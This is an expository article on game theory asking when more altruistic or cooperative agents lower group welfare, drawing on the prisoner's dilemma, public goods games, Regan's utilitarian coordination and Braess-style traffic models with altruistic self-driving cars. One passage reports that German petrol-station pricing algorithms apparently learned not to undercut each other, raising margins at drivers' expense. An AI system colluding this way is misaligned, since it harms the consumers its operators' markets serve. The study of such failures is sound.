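# Whether more cooperative agents can make a group worse off

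## What counts as a cooperative agent and as a worse outcome

In ordinary speech, a cooperative agent is one that cares how others fare, or that does its share of the common work without being forced to. Game theorists, biologists and economists have long studied what happens to a group as its members become more cooperative, and AI researchers now study it too. The group often does better, but in some settings a population of kinder agents ends up with less than a population of selfish ones would have.

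Affection between two siblings can leave both worse off in old age. Suppose they are fond of each other, and both know that if one reaches seventy with no savings, the other will help. Each then has a reason to spend a little more now and save a little less, so both can end up poorer than two siblings who expected no help and saved accordingly. Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull analysed this kind of case in 1988. As Alger and Weibull (2017) recount in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, both siblings would gain from a binding promise not to help.

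One could try to change the siblings or the rules they live under. A *disposition* is a lasting feature of an agent that shapes its choices, such as concern for a brother or a habit of always cooperating. A *mechanism* consists of the rules, payments, sanctions or procedures under which agents interact, such as a law that makes everyone pay into a pension. An *institution* is a mechanism that a community keeps up over time.

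Companies can choose, within limits, the dispositions of the AI agents they build, so research on "cooperative AI" covers both agents and institutions. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out the field's agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists both "cooperative dispositions" and the governance of agents among the ways to avoid conflict. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli lists agent properties worth measuring, including altruism, exploitability and readiness to support new institutions. Tilli does not claim that any of these is desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it operates. On the institutional side, Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, looks for mechanisms that make mutually beneficial outcomes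 stable without changing the agents' preferences, because whoever runs the platform where agents interact may have little control over those preferences.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the altruism weight

The standard model of a cooperation problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose, at the same time and with no binding agreement, whether to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0 it looks like this, the row agent's payoff coming first:

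| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The row agent gets more by defecting, whatever the column agent does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the column agent cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the column agent defects. Two selfish agents therefore both defect and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting.

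Now let the agents care about each other. The *altruism weight* α is how much an agent values another's payoff relative to its own, so that the agent tries to maximise

own payoff + α × the other's payoff.

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it counts the other's payoff as much as its own. Facing a cooperator, it values cooperating at 3 + 3α and defecting at 4 + 0α, so cooperating is at least as good when α ≥ 1/3. In general the threshold is (T − R)/(R − S), as Alger and Weibull show. The numerator is what the agent gains by defecting, and the denominator is what the other loses. Most people expect agents that care about each other to sustain cooperation where selfish agents cannot, and in this game they can if each values the other's payoff at least a third as much as its own.

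There is a catch. Mutual defection does not go away at α = 1/3. Against a defector, the altruist values cooperating at 0 + 4α and defecting at 2 + 2α, and defecting comes out ahead for every α below 1. Cooperating alone costs the agent 2 and brings the other only 2, so even a strong altruist has little reason to try it. Two agents with α = 1/2 thus have two equilibria, one with both cooperating and one with both defecting, and their concern for each other does not settle which one they land in. (Alger and Weibull at one point treat mutual defection as disappearing at the same threshold. That is true only when R + P equals T + S, and with these payoffs it does not.)

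For larger groups, the usual model is the *public goods game*. Suppose four people hold ten tokens each and may put any number into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. Each token contributed returns half a token to each person, so the contributor loses half a token while the other three gain one and a half between them. A selfish player contributes nothing and hopes to be a *free rider*, an agent that benefits from others' contributions and gives little or nothing itself. If everyone reasons this way, each person ends up with ten tokens instead of the twenty they would each have if everyone contributed everything.

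An altruist prefers to contribute here when 1.5α exceeds 0.5, so the threshold is again α = 1/3. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, this preference does not depend on what the others do, so above the threshold full contribution is the only equilibrium.

Alger and Weibull also describe a version without such a sharp switch, in which each player's payoff is the square root of the group's total contributions minus the square of the player's own. This version has a single symmetric equilibrium, where contributions rise steadily with altruism. In a group of four, each player's payoff is about 0.94 when α is 0, 1.10 when α is 1/3 and 1.19 when α is 1. The last figure is the highest payoff possible when all players contribute equally.

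### What people mean by "cooperative"

Researchers often define cooperation as a willingness to incur personal costs to benefit a group, the wording used in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, a 2026 paper on teams of language-model agents. This definition covers at least three kinds of agent. The first places weight on others' payoffs, which α measures. The second, an *unconditional cooperator*, follows a fixed rule of cooperating whatever the others do. The third is an AI system trained to be helpful and agreeable, which users readily describe as cooperative although nobody gave it such a weight or rule.

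All three may well cooperate with a partner who cooperates, and an observer could not then tell them apart. Their behavior differs when the partner defects. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent with α = 1/2 defects against a known defector, because cooperating is worth 2 to it and defecting is worth 3. It therefore acts like a *conditional cooperator*, an agent that cooperates if others do and stops if they do not, though it isn't following a rule to do so. The unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating and gets 0. The agreeable system's behavior is harder to predict because it depends on what its training rewarded.

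Some language models look more like rule-followers than altruists. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put them in a collective-risk dilemma, a public goods game in which the group must reach a target to avoid a likely loss. When scripted partners made every contribution a loss, no model chose the best response, which was to contribute nothing. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Contributions at that stage no longer protected anyone, so a habit of contributing explains this behaviour better than concern for the group does.

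In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small language model showed agreeableness in bargaining by often conceding too much once it met resistance. After further training, which included reinforcement learning, it held favourable positions for longer and conceded mainly on points that had little effect on its own outcome. Its earlier concessions are better described as giving in to pressure than as concern for its counterpart.

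An assistant that is helpful to its own user can still leave the users as a group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each AI agent served one user with a single agent that served all of them. The teams produced worse group outcomes in every environment. In the one built around personal assistants, the single agent fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often as the teams did. People are nevertheless likely to want assistants devoted to them. According to *Cooperative Agents*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, most people would choose an assistant that protects their own interests over one that always puts the common good first.

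These differences limit what one can infer from any single study. A theorem about α does not directly apply to a model that contributes out of habit, and an experiment on agreeable chatbots does not test whether altruism is harmful. Tilli expects current models' leanings to come mainly from fine-tuning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and doubts that they reveal much about later agents trained for other purposes.

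### Worse than what?

*Social welfare* is the sum of the agents' material payoffs. It leaves out the satisfaction they take in each other's payoffs, because counting it would make welfare rise even when material payoffs stayed the same. For example, two agents stuck in mutual defection get 2 each. If both are given an altruism weight of 1/2, each values the same outcome at 3, because each also enjoys half of what the other has. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, measure costs in the same way, arguing that the performance of a system should not depend on how its members perceive it.

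The next choice is whether to compare a group's outcome with the best possible one or with the one selfish agents would have reached. People easily confuse the two. In Alger and Weibull's public goods game, agents with α = 1/3 fall short of the best possible payoff (1.10 against 1.19) but beat selfish agents (0.94), so their altruism is insufficient but not harmful. Only a comparison with the all-selfish outcome can support the claim that altruism made a group worse off. By that standard, the finding of Paliskara and colleagues is not evidence against helpfulness as such, because they compared their teams with a central coordinator, not with a team of less helpful agents.

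When a game has several equilibria, the answer also depends on which one we look at. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising α from 0 to 1/2 lifts the total in the best equilibrium from 4 to 6 but leaves the total in the worst at 4. Computer scientists call the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost the *price of anarchy*, and the same ratio for the best equilibrium the *price of stability*. The two can move in opposite directions as α changes.

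*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) studies games in which agents choose among resources, such as roads, whose delays grow in proportion to the number of users. As agents go from selfishness to weighting others equally with themselves (α = 1), the worst-case price of anarchy rises from 2.5 to 3, while the price of stability falls from about 1.58 to 1. So among full altruists an optimal outcome is always an equilibrium, but the worst equilibrium can be further from optimal than any equilibrium among selfish agents.

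Bounds like these describe the worst game in a class. They show that harm is possible, because if no game with selfish agents exceeds 2.5, then a game that gets close to 3 with altruists must have a worse outcome in its worst equilibrium than it had with selfish agents. They don't show that harm is common, which depends on which equilibrium agents typically reach. Theory is not much help in predicting this. Hammond and colleagues call the idea that one can always identify the "right" equilibrium contentious, and Chen and colleagues note that agents with limited computing power may not find an equilibrium at all. Experiments and simulations record where agents actually end up, but only in the settings they test.

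The sum of payoffs also doesn't show how they are distributed. When one agent cooperates and the other defects, total welfare is 4, the same as under mutual defection, but the payoffs are 0 and 4 instead of 2 and 2. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure* presents the welfare of the worst-off member as a measure alongside the sum, and by that measure the outcome is much worse. Adding an unconditional cooperator to a population of defectors can therefore look neutral by the sum but very harmful by the welfare of the worst-off member.

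Finally, a game usually affects people besides the agents in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners do well if both keep silent, but this is bad for whoever they robbed. Dafoe and colleagues give other examples, such as students who share answers in an exam and firms that coordinate their prices. Hammond and colleagues summarise a study of petrol in Germany, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, probably because the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. This failure differs from the siblings' one because the stations profited at drivers' expense, whereas the siblings' concern for each other harms the siblings themselves.

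## Theory of single encounters: how concern for others creates coordination problems

Two students are about to sit an exam that their teacher grades on a curve, so each one's mark depends partly on how well the other does. A situation like this can illustrate a result that Corts (2006), in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, reached with a simple game-theoretic model: concern for others can create a coordination problem where selfish agents have none. Studying teaches a student something and raises her mark, but it also drags down the mark of a classmate who has not studied. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, the row student's coming first (the numbers are only illustrative):

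| | Column studies | Column doesn't study |
|---|---|---|
| **Row studies** | 5, 5 | 6, 0 |
| **Row doesn't study** | 0, 6 | 4, 4 |

A selfish student studies regardless of what the other does, because studying gets her 5 instead of 0 if the other studies, and 6 instead of 4 if the other doesn't. Two selfish students therefore both study, and their total of 10 is the highest possible in the game.

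Now give both students an altruism weight of 1, so that each values an outcome at the sum of the two payoffs:

| | Column studies | Column doesn't study |
|---|---|---|
| **Row studies** | 10, 10 | 6, 6 |
| **Row doesn't study** | 6, 6 | 8, 8 |

Both studying is still an equilibrium, but now neither studying is one too. A student who expects her friend not to study won't study either, since studying would raise her own payoff by 2 but lower her friend's payoff by 4. The friend reasons the same way, so they end up with a total of 8, whereas two selfish students would have had 10. For this to happen, α only has to be above 1/2, which is the gain of 2 divided by the loss of 4.

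*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) defines *altruistic perversity* as a population containing altruists reaching a worse equilibrium than an all-selfish one would. Mutual concern adds a second equilibrium to both the prisoner's dilemma and the exam game. The new equilibrium is better than the original in the prisoner's dilemma but worse in the exam game.

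### Harm with only one equilibrium

Corts has a second result, which does not depend on agents landing in the wrong equilibrium. If agents care somewhat about others but weight their own payoffs more heavily, total welfare can fall even when the game has a single equilibrium. This can happen when the agents are in different positions. Suppose Ann has savings and must decide whether to cover Ben's bills, while Ben decides, without knowing her choice, whether to be careful or reckless with money. Ann's payoff comes first, and the numbers are again illustrative:

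| | Ben is careful | Ben is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann doesn't pay** | 10, 10 | 10, 0 |
| **Ann pays** | 9, 13 | 2, 17 |

If both are selfish, Ann doesn't pay, Ben is careful, and the total is 20. Now suppose each has α = 1/2. If Ben is careful, paying costs Ann 1 and brings him 3. If he is reckless, it costs her 8 and brings him 17. Either way, Ben gains more than twice what Ann gives up, so she pays. Ben can then gain 4 by being reckless, at a cost to Ann of 7. He counts only half of her loss, or 3.5, so he is reckless, and the total is 19, which is lower than when both were selfish. If Ben had counted her loss in full, he would have stayed careful, and the total would have been 22.

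Welfare in this example is 20 when α = 0, 19 when α = 1/2 and 22 when α = 1. An altruist gives something up only when the other person gains more than the altruist loses, so Ann's decision to pay would raise the total if Ben didn't change his behaviour. Welfare dips because Ben does change it, and an altruist with α = 1/2 is still willing to gain 4 by making someone else lose 7. The two siblings who undersave because each expects the other's help have a similar problem, except that each is in both Ann's position and Ben's.

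### Do people who all aim at the common good reach it?

Philosophers found the coordination problem well before Corts, while debating utilitarianism. *Act-utilitarians* hold that each person should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone, which corresponds to α = 1. In 1967 David Hodgson asked whether a group of perfect act-utilitarians would bring about the best consequences.

Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* retells Hodgson's game with two footballers. One has the ball and can pass it left or right, and the other must run left or right at the same moment to meet it. They have an 11% chance of scoring if both go right, a 10% chance if both go left, and no chance if they go different ways. Their coach tells them both to go right. One player objects that going right is a good choice for him only if his teammate does too, and the coach has given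 the teammate no better reason to go right than he has given the player. The two players want the same thing, so selfishness can't cause the difficulty. The coach is telling them what they should do as a pair, but the player has asked what he should do himself, given what he expects of his teammate.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, made the point precise with two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The world is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the right thing by act-utilitarian standards, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. But the outcome is still 4 worse than if both had pushed.

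Regan grants that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. J. L. Mackie argued along these lines that rational, well-informed people of goodwill would choose as if they had agreed on a plan. But Regan denies that act-utilitarianism implies that both should push, since both agents satisfy that principle when neither pushes. The argument that they must act identically because their positions are identical does not help either. Regan changes the numbers so that the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. If they must act alike, they can get at most 3. They can get 4 only by acting differently, although nothing distinguishes them.

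Regan also proved that whenever a group produces the best result it can, every member is doing the best individual act. If one member could improve the result by acting differently, the group could have done better, so its result wasn't the best. Full altruists therefore never face a true prisoner's dilemma, in which doing the right thing individually rules out the best joint result. The best outcome is always an equilibrium for them, and the only problem is that there may be other equilibria.

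*Doing Our "Best"?* (Hayward 2023) gives a more lifelike case. Henry, a graduate who wants to do as much good as possible, learns that political reform would do the most good but needs many people, and that he alone would do better to earn money and give it to charity. His equally altruistic friends get the same advice and follow it. The reforms fail because the people who would have worked for them are earning money instead, so the pessimism about politics is partly self-fulfilling. Hayward assumes that the odds of success depend almost entirely on how many people are willing to take part. This is optimistic, since reforms also have opponents, but the case has the same structure as Whiff and Poof.

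Corts compares altruists with selfish agents, whereas Hodgson and Regan compared them with the best they could have done. Hodgson and Regan showed that goodwill isn't enough to reach the best outcome, but not that it makes things worse. Two selfish footballers who would each get a bonus for a goal face the same coordination problem as two devoted ones. In the exam game, selfish students have no coordination problem, and concern for each other creates one.

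### When can altruists do worse than selfish agents?

Hill and colleagues looked for a general condition. They study a very large population in which every agent either cooperates or defects, and each gets the average payoff from meeting everyone else. With R, S, T and P standing for the same payoffs as before, and u for the share of agents who cooperate, the average payoff is

W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P.

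Selfish agents choose the action that gives them the highest payoff. Altruists here have α = 1, so they cooperate if one more cooperator would raise W and defect if one more would lower it. Hill and colleagues prove that altruistic perversity can occur only if W is *convex*, meaning that its graph curves upward. This requires R + P to be at least as large as S + T, so a pair of cooperators and a pair of defectors must together produce at least as much as two mixed pairs.

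If the graph of W has a single peak, altruists always move the group towards it. There may be too few of them to reach it, but they can't leave the group worse off than selfish agents would. Hill and colleagues give an example with R = 3, S = 1, T = 6 and P = 2. Selfish agents all defect and get 2 each. If enough of the population is altruistic, three quarters of it cooperates and the average payoff rises to about 3.1. If the graph is a valley instead, with a high point at each end, altruists who move in whichever direction raises W may end up at the lower of the two. They may also get stuck at the bottom, where the graph is flat and neither direction looks better.

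A convex W is necessary for harm but doesn't guarantee it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, W is u² + 2. This is lowest when nobody cooperates, and selfish agents already don't cooperate, so altruists can't make things worse. Altruists can do harm in a prisoner's dilemma only if a cooperator and a defector also produce less in total than two defectors would (S + T < 2P). The theorem covers only games in which all agents have the same two options and payoffs, so it does not apply to Ann and Ben.

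For an example of harm, Hill and colleagues take a prisoner's dilemma with R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20. Cooperation is barely worth having here, since mutual cooperation pays only 1 more than mutual defection, while a cooperator who meets a defector loses almost everything. The formula becomes

W(u) = 18u² − 17u + 20.

If everyone is selfish, everyone defects and W is 20. W is lowest at u = 17/36, where about 47% cooperate and W is 20 − 289/72, or just under 16. At that point one more cooperator neither raises nor lowers W, so altruists have no reason to change their behavior. Selfish agents always defect. The state is therefore an equilibrium if altruists make up at least 17/36 of the population, and W is about 20% lower than in the selfish equilibrium. Hill and colleagues define the *perversity index* as welfare in the worst equilibrium with altruists present, divided by welfare in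 the best all-selfish equilibrium. Here it is about 16/20, or 0.8.

As defined, the index can mislead, because it is below 1 even without altruists in a game where selfish agents already have a good and a bad equilibrium. Here selfish agents have only one equilibrium, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

### How much does a worst equilibrium prove?

The equilibrium at 17/36, where W is lowest, is unstable. If chance adds a few cooperators, one more raises W, so every altruist wants to cooperate, and if a few drop out, every altruist wants to defect. When the whole population is altruistic, the only stable equilibria are everyone defecting (20) and everyone cooperating (21), and neither is worse than the selfish outcome. The 20% loss is therefore weak evidence that a fully altruistic population would suffer in this game.

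Now suppose the population is mixed, with 60% altruists, who all cooperate, and 40% selfish agents, who defect. The formula gives an average payoff, W, of about 16.3, still far below 20, but this time a small push changes nothing. Altruists get 13 each and selfish agents 21.2. An altruist who defected would therefore gain 8.2, but the others would lose 12.8 in total, so no altruist wants to stop cooperating. If all the altruists stopped together, the average would return to 20.

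By the same calculation, cooperation by all the altruists is a stable equilibrium whenever they make up more than 17/36 of the population, or about 47%, but it beats universal defection only when they make up more than 17/18, or about 94%. Between those shares, a group can be stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for it than universal defection, even though each altruist is right to keep cooperating given what the others do.

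The bad equilibrium in the exam game also survives small but not large changes in what the students expect of each other, even though both are altruists. A fully altruistic student will study if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that her friend will, so two students with no idea what to expect of each other would probably both study. Whiff should likewise push if he thinks there is more than a three-in-eight chance that Poof will. These bad equilibria require fairly pessimistic expectations, and the theory can't predict how often people are that pessimistic.

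### Reaching the better equilibrium

Regan proved that a group of full altruists always has an equilibrium that maximises welfare. In the mixed population just described, there is also an equilibrium in which all the altruists defect, and it is no worse than the selfish one. In these cases, altruists need a way to choose between equilibria.

Talking is the obvious remedy, since full altruists rank all the outcomes in the same order and so have no motive to mislead each other. Hodgson doubted that even this would work, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* sets out his argument. Telling the truth does good only if the listener expects the truth, and a perfect act-utilitarian tells the truth only when it does good. The speaker must therefore expect to be believed before telling the truth, and the listener must expect the truth before believing, so neither has a reason to go first.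 Regan's proof partly answers this. If honest speech belongs to the best pattern of behaviour, people who speak honestly are each doing the right thing. He says that such practices are possible among act-utilitarians but may still fail to arise.

In real life, people start with a shared language and a habit of believing each other, so the worry hardly matters for two students with telephones, though it matters more in a large anonymous population. Talking would not help Ann and Ben at all, because even if Ben promised to be careful, with α = 1/2 he would still prefer to be reckless, and Ann would know it.

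People often coordinate without talking. Sugden describes Thomas Schelling's work on *focal points*, options that stand out enough for each person to expect the other to pick them. For example, a couple who lose each other in a department store might both go to the lost-and-found desk. An outcome that is best for everyone stands out in much the same way. Sugden explains such coordination by *team reasoning*, in which people ask which combination of actions is best for the group and then do their part in it. Gold and Sugden trace the idea to Hodgson and Regan in *Theories of Team Agency*.

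In Regan's own version, each agent first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then does its part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside the group as given. If Poof is going to leave his button alone whatever happens, Whiff leaves his alone too and saves the 6. If both are cooperators and recognise each other, both push. Regan proves that however many agents follow this procedure, they do as well as they can as a group, and that no theory that specifies only which acts to perform can guarantee this. The difficult part in practice is finding out who the cooperators are. Hayward's Henry is stuck at that step, because working for reform makes sense only if enough of his friends are also reasoning as a team. Hayward concludes that utilitarians should accept individual reasons and team reasons as equally fundamental.

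Alger and Weibull examine another way out, a disposition they call *Homo moralis*. An agent of this kind partly asks what would happen if others did as it does, in the spirit of Kant's ethics. With one partner, it maximises

(1 − κ) × its own payoff as things are + κ × its own payoff if the partner acted as it does,

where κ, the degree of morality, runs from 0 to 1. In the exam game this makes a striking difference. Facing a friend who doesn't study, a moralist values studying at 6 − κ and not studying at 4, so she studies whatever her κ. The concern that traps altruists has no hold on her, because she is not thinking about her friend's mark.

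In Alger and Weibull's own example, agents choose between two norms, A and B. An agent who follows A gets a for every other agent who also follows A, and an agent who follows B gets b for every other agent who also follows B. A is the better norm (a > b). If everyone follows B, no altruist will switch to A, however large α is, because switching alone would earn the altruist nothing and reduce everyone else's payoff by b. Moralists switch once κ exceeds b/a, which is 0.6 for Whiff and Poof. The remedy is weaker in Hill and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where applying the same formula shows that a moralist surrounded by defectors cooperates only if κ is above 0.95.

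Moralists can also do harm. If everyone else in a group is selfish and follows B, a lone moralist may switch to A, losing its own payoff and reducing each of the others' payoffs by b. An altruist would have kept following B. The moralist may also start a movement, since people with a lower κ will switch once enough others have. Alger and Weibull give two examples, each with a group of 100. In the first, one person switches, and the total then grows to 5, 10, 16, 32 and finally 100. In the second, five people switch at once and the total grows to 12, 18 and 21, but then stops because everyone left will switch only after at least 22 people have. The thresholds in the second group imply that A is less than three times as good as B. With 21 people following A and 79 following B, the group therefore gets at least a quarter less than if nobody had switched.

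## Theory of congestion: Braess's paradox and altruistic drivers

In models of road traffic, the harm or benefit of altruism can be measured in minutes of travel time. Drivers choose among several routes, and roads slow down gradually as they fill. Easley and Kleinberg (2012) point out in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* that a driver can't judge a route in isolation, because its speed depends on congestion. Theorists call such situations *congestion games*.

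### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, some through town A and some through town B. The road from Start to A takes x/100 minutes when x drivers use it, and so does the road from B to End. The other two roads, from A to End and from Start to B, take 45 minutes however many drivers use them. The drivers split evenly, because if one route had more traffic, it would be slower and some of its drivers would switch. With 2,000 on each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

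Now suppose someone builds a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. Reaching B through A takes at most 40 minutes, even if all 4,000 drivers do it, while the direct road takes 45. From A, reaching End through B also takes at most 40 minutes instead of 45. So every selfish driver goes from Start to A to B to End, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because either of the old routes would now take 85 minutes.

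### What an altruistic driver counts

An altruistic driver also counts the time she adds to other people's trips. If a road takes ℓ(x) minutes with x cars on it, one more car delays each of the others by ℓ′(x), the slope of ℓ, and so delays them by x·ℓ′(x) in total. With altruism weight α, the driver treats the cost of using the road as

ℓ(x) + α·x·ℓ′(x).

When α = 1, this is the road's *marginal cost*, the total time that one more car adds for everyone, including its own driver. A toll equal to the second term would give a selfish driver the same reason to switch roads. On a road that takes x/100 minutes, the marginal cost is x/100 + x/100, or x/50 minutes. On a road that always takes 45 minutes, it is 45 minutes.

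If all 4,000 drivers have α = 1, only 500 use the link, and 1,750 take each of the old routes. This puts 2,250 cars on the road from Start to A, the point at which its marginal cost reaches 45 minutes and going through A to reach B is no longer worthwhile. The 500 drivers take 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. This is slightly better than without the link and is the lowest average possible. HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from a mathematics lab at Heidelberg University, gives the same comparison, with 80 minutes for selfish drivers and slightly under 65 at best.

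Weaker altruism also helps. By the same calculation, the average is 67.5 minutes when everyone has α = 1/2, and the link does no harm once α reaches 0.8. If half the drivers are full altruists and half are selfish, the selfish drivers use the link and take 60 minutes, while the altruists avoid it and take 75. Both groups take less than the 80 minutes everyone spends when all are selfish, so the original paradox is no case against altruism.

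Full altruists do well here because they can't get stuck above the lowest total travel time if they keep switching to routes that reduce it. This holds whenever traffic consists of very many cars and each road's delay rises at a steady or increasing rate, since total travel time then has no local minimum above its lowest level. In the two-strategy games of the previous section, altruists could get stuck because welfare had a valley. The argument for traffic assumes that every driver is an altruist.

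### Mixed traffic can be slower than selfish traffic

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, asks what happens if only some cars are altruistic, such as a fleet of benevolent self-driving cars among human commuters. ("Nonatomic" means that each car is a negligible part of the traffic.) He measures the harm by the perversity index. Since traffic models compare costs, an index above 1 means that altruists made things worse. Three roads are enough to produce the largest possible harm. In minutes, with 1,000 driverless cars and 1,000 ordinary ones, his example looks like this:

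| Road | Travel time in minutes | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Long road | 40 | everyone |
| Narrow road | x/50 | everyone |
| Motorway | 20 | ordinary cars only |

If all the cars are selfish, the driverless ones take the narrow road, the ordinary ones take the motorway, and everyone arrives in 20 minutes. No other arrangement has a lower total travel time.

If the driverless cars are programmed with α = 1, the long road is just as good by their measure as the narrow one, because each car on the narrow road adds 40 minutes to total travel time, 20 for itself and 20 spread over the other cars. As driverless cars move to the long road, the narrow road becomes slightly faster than the motorway, and ordinary drivers switch to it until it is full again. Eventually the driverless cars all spend 40 minutes on the long road, the ordinary drivers all spend 20 on the narrow road, and the motorway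 is empty. The average travel time is then 30 minutes, 1.5 times what it was.

Each altruist spent an extra 20 minutes travelling to save the other drivers 20 minutes in total. Total travel time would have stayed the same if the others had kept to their routes. But an ordinary driver took each altruist's place and saved no time by switching, because the motorway was just as fast.

When the long road takes exactly 40 minutes, altruists are indifferent between it and the narrow road, so the original, harmless pattern is still an equilibrium. But the harm doesn't depend on this tie. If the long road takes 39 minutes, altruists strictly prefer it whenever the narrow road carries more than 975 cars, and ordinary drivers keep the narrow road filled to 1,000. The harmful pattern is then the only equilibrium, and the average trip takes 29.5 minutes.

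The harm depends on the ban. If driverless cars could use the motorway, the altruists would take it, since it takes 20 minutes and they would delay nobody. The average would then return to 20 minutes. The ban leaves them with only a slow way to avoid delaying others. A regulator that let driverless cars onto ordinary streets but not motorways could create such a situation.

Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, prove that putting one operator in charge of the whole fleet does not change the equilibria if the operator also minimises everyone's total travel time, it takes the human drivers' routes as given, and delays rise at a steady or increasing rate as traffic increases. The altruists here do not anticipate how the other drivers will respond. An operator that predicted this response and committed to its routes in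 advance would leave its cars on the narrow road and keep the average at 20 minutes.

### How large the harm can get

Brown proves that no network in a broad class can do worse than the three roads. The class consists of *series-parallel* networks, which one can build up by joining roads end to end or side by side. If p is the highest power of x in the delay formulas, and s is the share of altruists or of selfish drivers, whichever is smaller, the perversity index is at most

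1 + p·s.

With linear delays (p = 1) and an even split (s = 1/2), this gives 1.5.

Part of the proof relies on the fact that, on these networks, selfish drivers never lose when other drivers become altruistic, so the altruists bear all of the harm. An altruist won't take a route with a higher marginal cost than the one she would have used as a selfish driver, and a road's marginal cost is at most 1 + p times its delay. Her trip can therefore take at most 1 + p times as long as it did when everyone was selfish. If altruists make up a share a of the traffic, the average travel time can rise by a factor of at most (1 − a) + a(1 + p) = 1 + p·a. When altruists are in the majority, Brown uses another argument to show that the selfish share limits the increase, because a small number of selfish drivers can't do much harm by changing routes.

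Brown compares 1.5 with 4/3, the price of anarchy for selfish drivers when delays are linear. The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example of that loss in 1920. A wide road always takes 60 minutes, and a narrow one takes 60 minutes if all the drivers use it but proportionally less if fewer do. Selfish drivers all take the narrow road and spend 60 minutes, while an even split would cut the average to 45.

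The comparison supports the title of Brown's paper only for worst cases, because the two ratios come from different networks. If half the drivers in Pigou's example are altruists, they take the wide road and the average drops from 60 minutes to the ideal 45. On Brown's three roads, selfish drivers already achieve the ideal average, and altruists raise it. Brown shows that half-altruistic traffic on its worst network is further from the optimum than selfish traffic is on any network. With linear delays, this holds whenever the altruists' share is between one third and two thirds.

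The contrast is larger when delay rises more steeply with traffic. Traffic engineers often use a formula in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. For that case (p = 4), Brown's formulas give a perversity index of up to 3 and a price of anarchy of about 2.15 for selfish drivers.

### When altruists are sure to help

On some networks, altruists can never make traffic slower than if everyone were selfish. Brown reports an earlier result that this holds on every network of parallel roads, provided that every driver can use every road. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) extends the guarantee to all series-parallel networks where every driver can use every possible route. There, turning a few more selfish drivers into altruists never raises total travel time, however many altruists there already are.

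The three roads above violate the condition of equal access. Hill and Brown's example for the other condition involves a forbidden turn, and it can be restated with Braess's network. In this version, the two 45-minute roads take 20 minutes each, and a new bypass straight from Start to End takes 60. The free link runs only from A to B, so a driver who reaches B by a fixed-time road can't go on to A and take the other fixed-time road. If A and B were a single junction, that move would be a forbidden turn, and the network would be series-parallel. Selfish drivers split evenly between the two old routes, and every trip takes 40 minutes.

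Suppose 2,000 of the drivers become full altruists. On either of the old routes, an altruist's marginal cost is 40 + 20 = 60 minutes, the same as on the bypass. If the altruists take the bypass, the selfish drivers each take both congestible roads, crossing the link between them, and their trip still takes 40 minutes. The average rises to 50 minutes, a quarter more than when everyone was selfish. If the bypass takes 58 minutes instead, the altruists strictly prefer it, and the average in the only equilibrium is 49 minutes. If the link ran both ways, the altruists could use both fixed-time roads, arrive in 40 minutes and delay nobody.

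In both examples, a rule keeps the altruists off a route where they would be out of everyone's way without adding to their own travel time. Real road networks have many one-way streets and restricted lanes, so they often fail Hill and Brown's conditions. Failing the conditions removes the guarantee, but it doesn't mean that altruists will make traffic worse. The original Braess network also fails them, and altruists improve traffic there whatever share of the drivers they make up.

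Yi and Wei identify a case in which replacing selfish drivers with altruists does not change total travel time, because both rank the routes in the same order. This happens if all routes take equally long when empty and delays on all roads grow with the same power of traffic.

### Small groups of altruists

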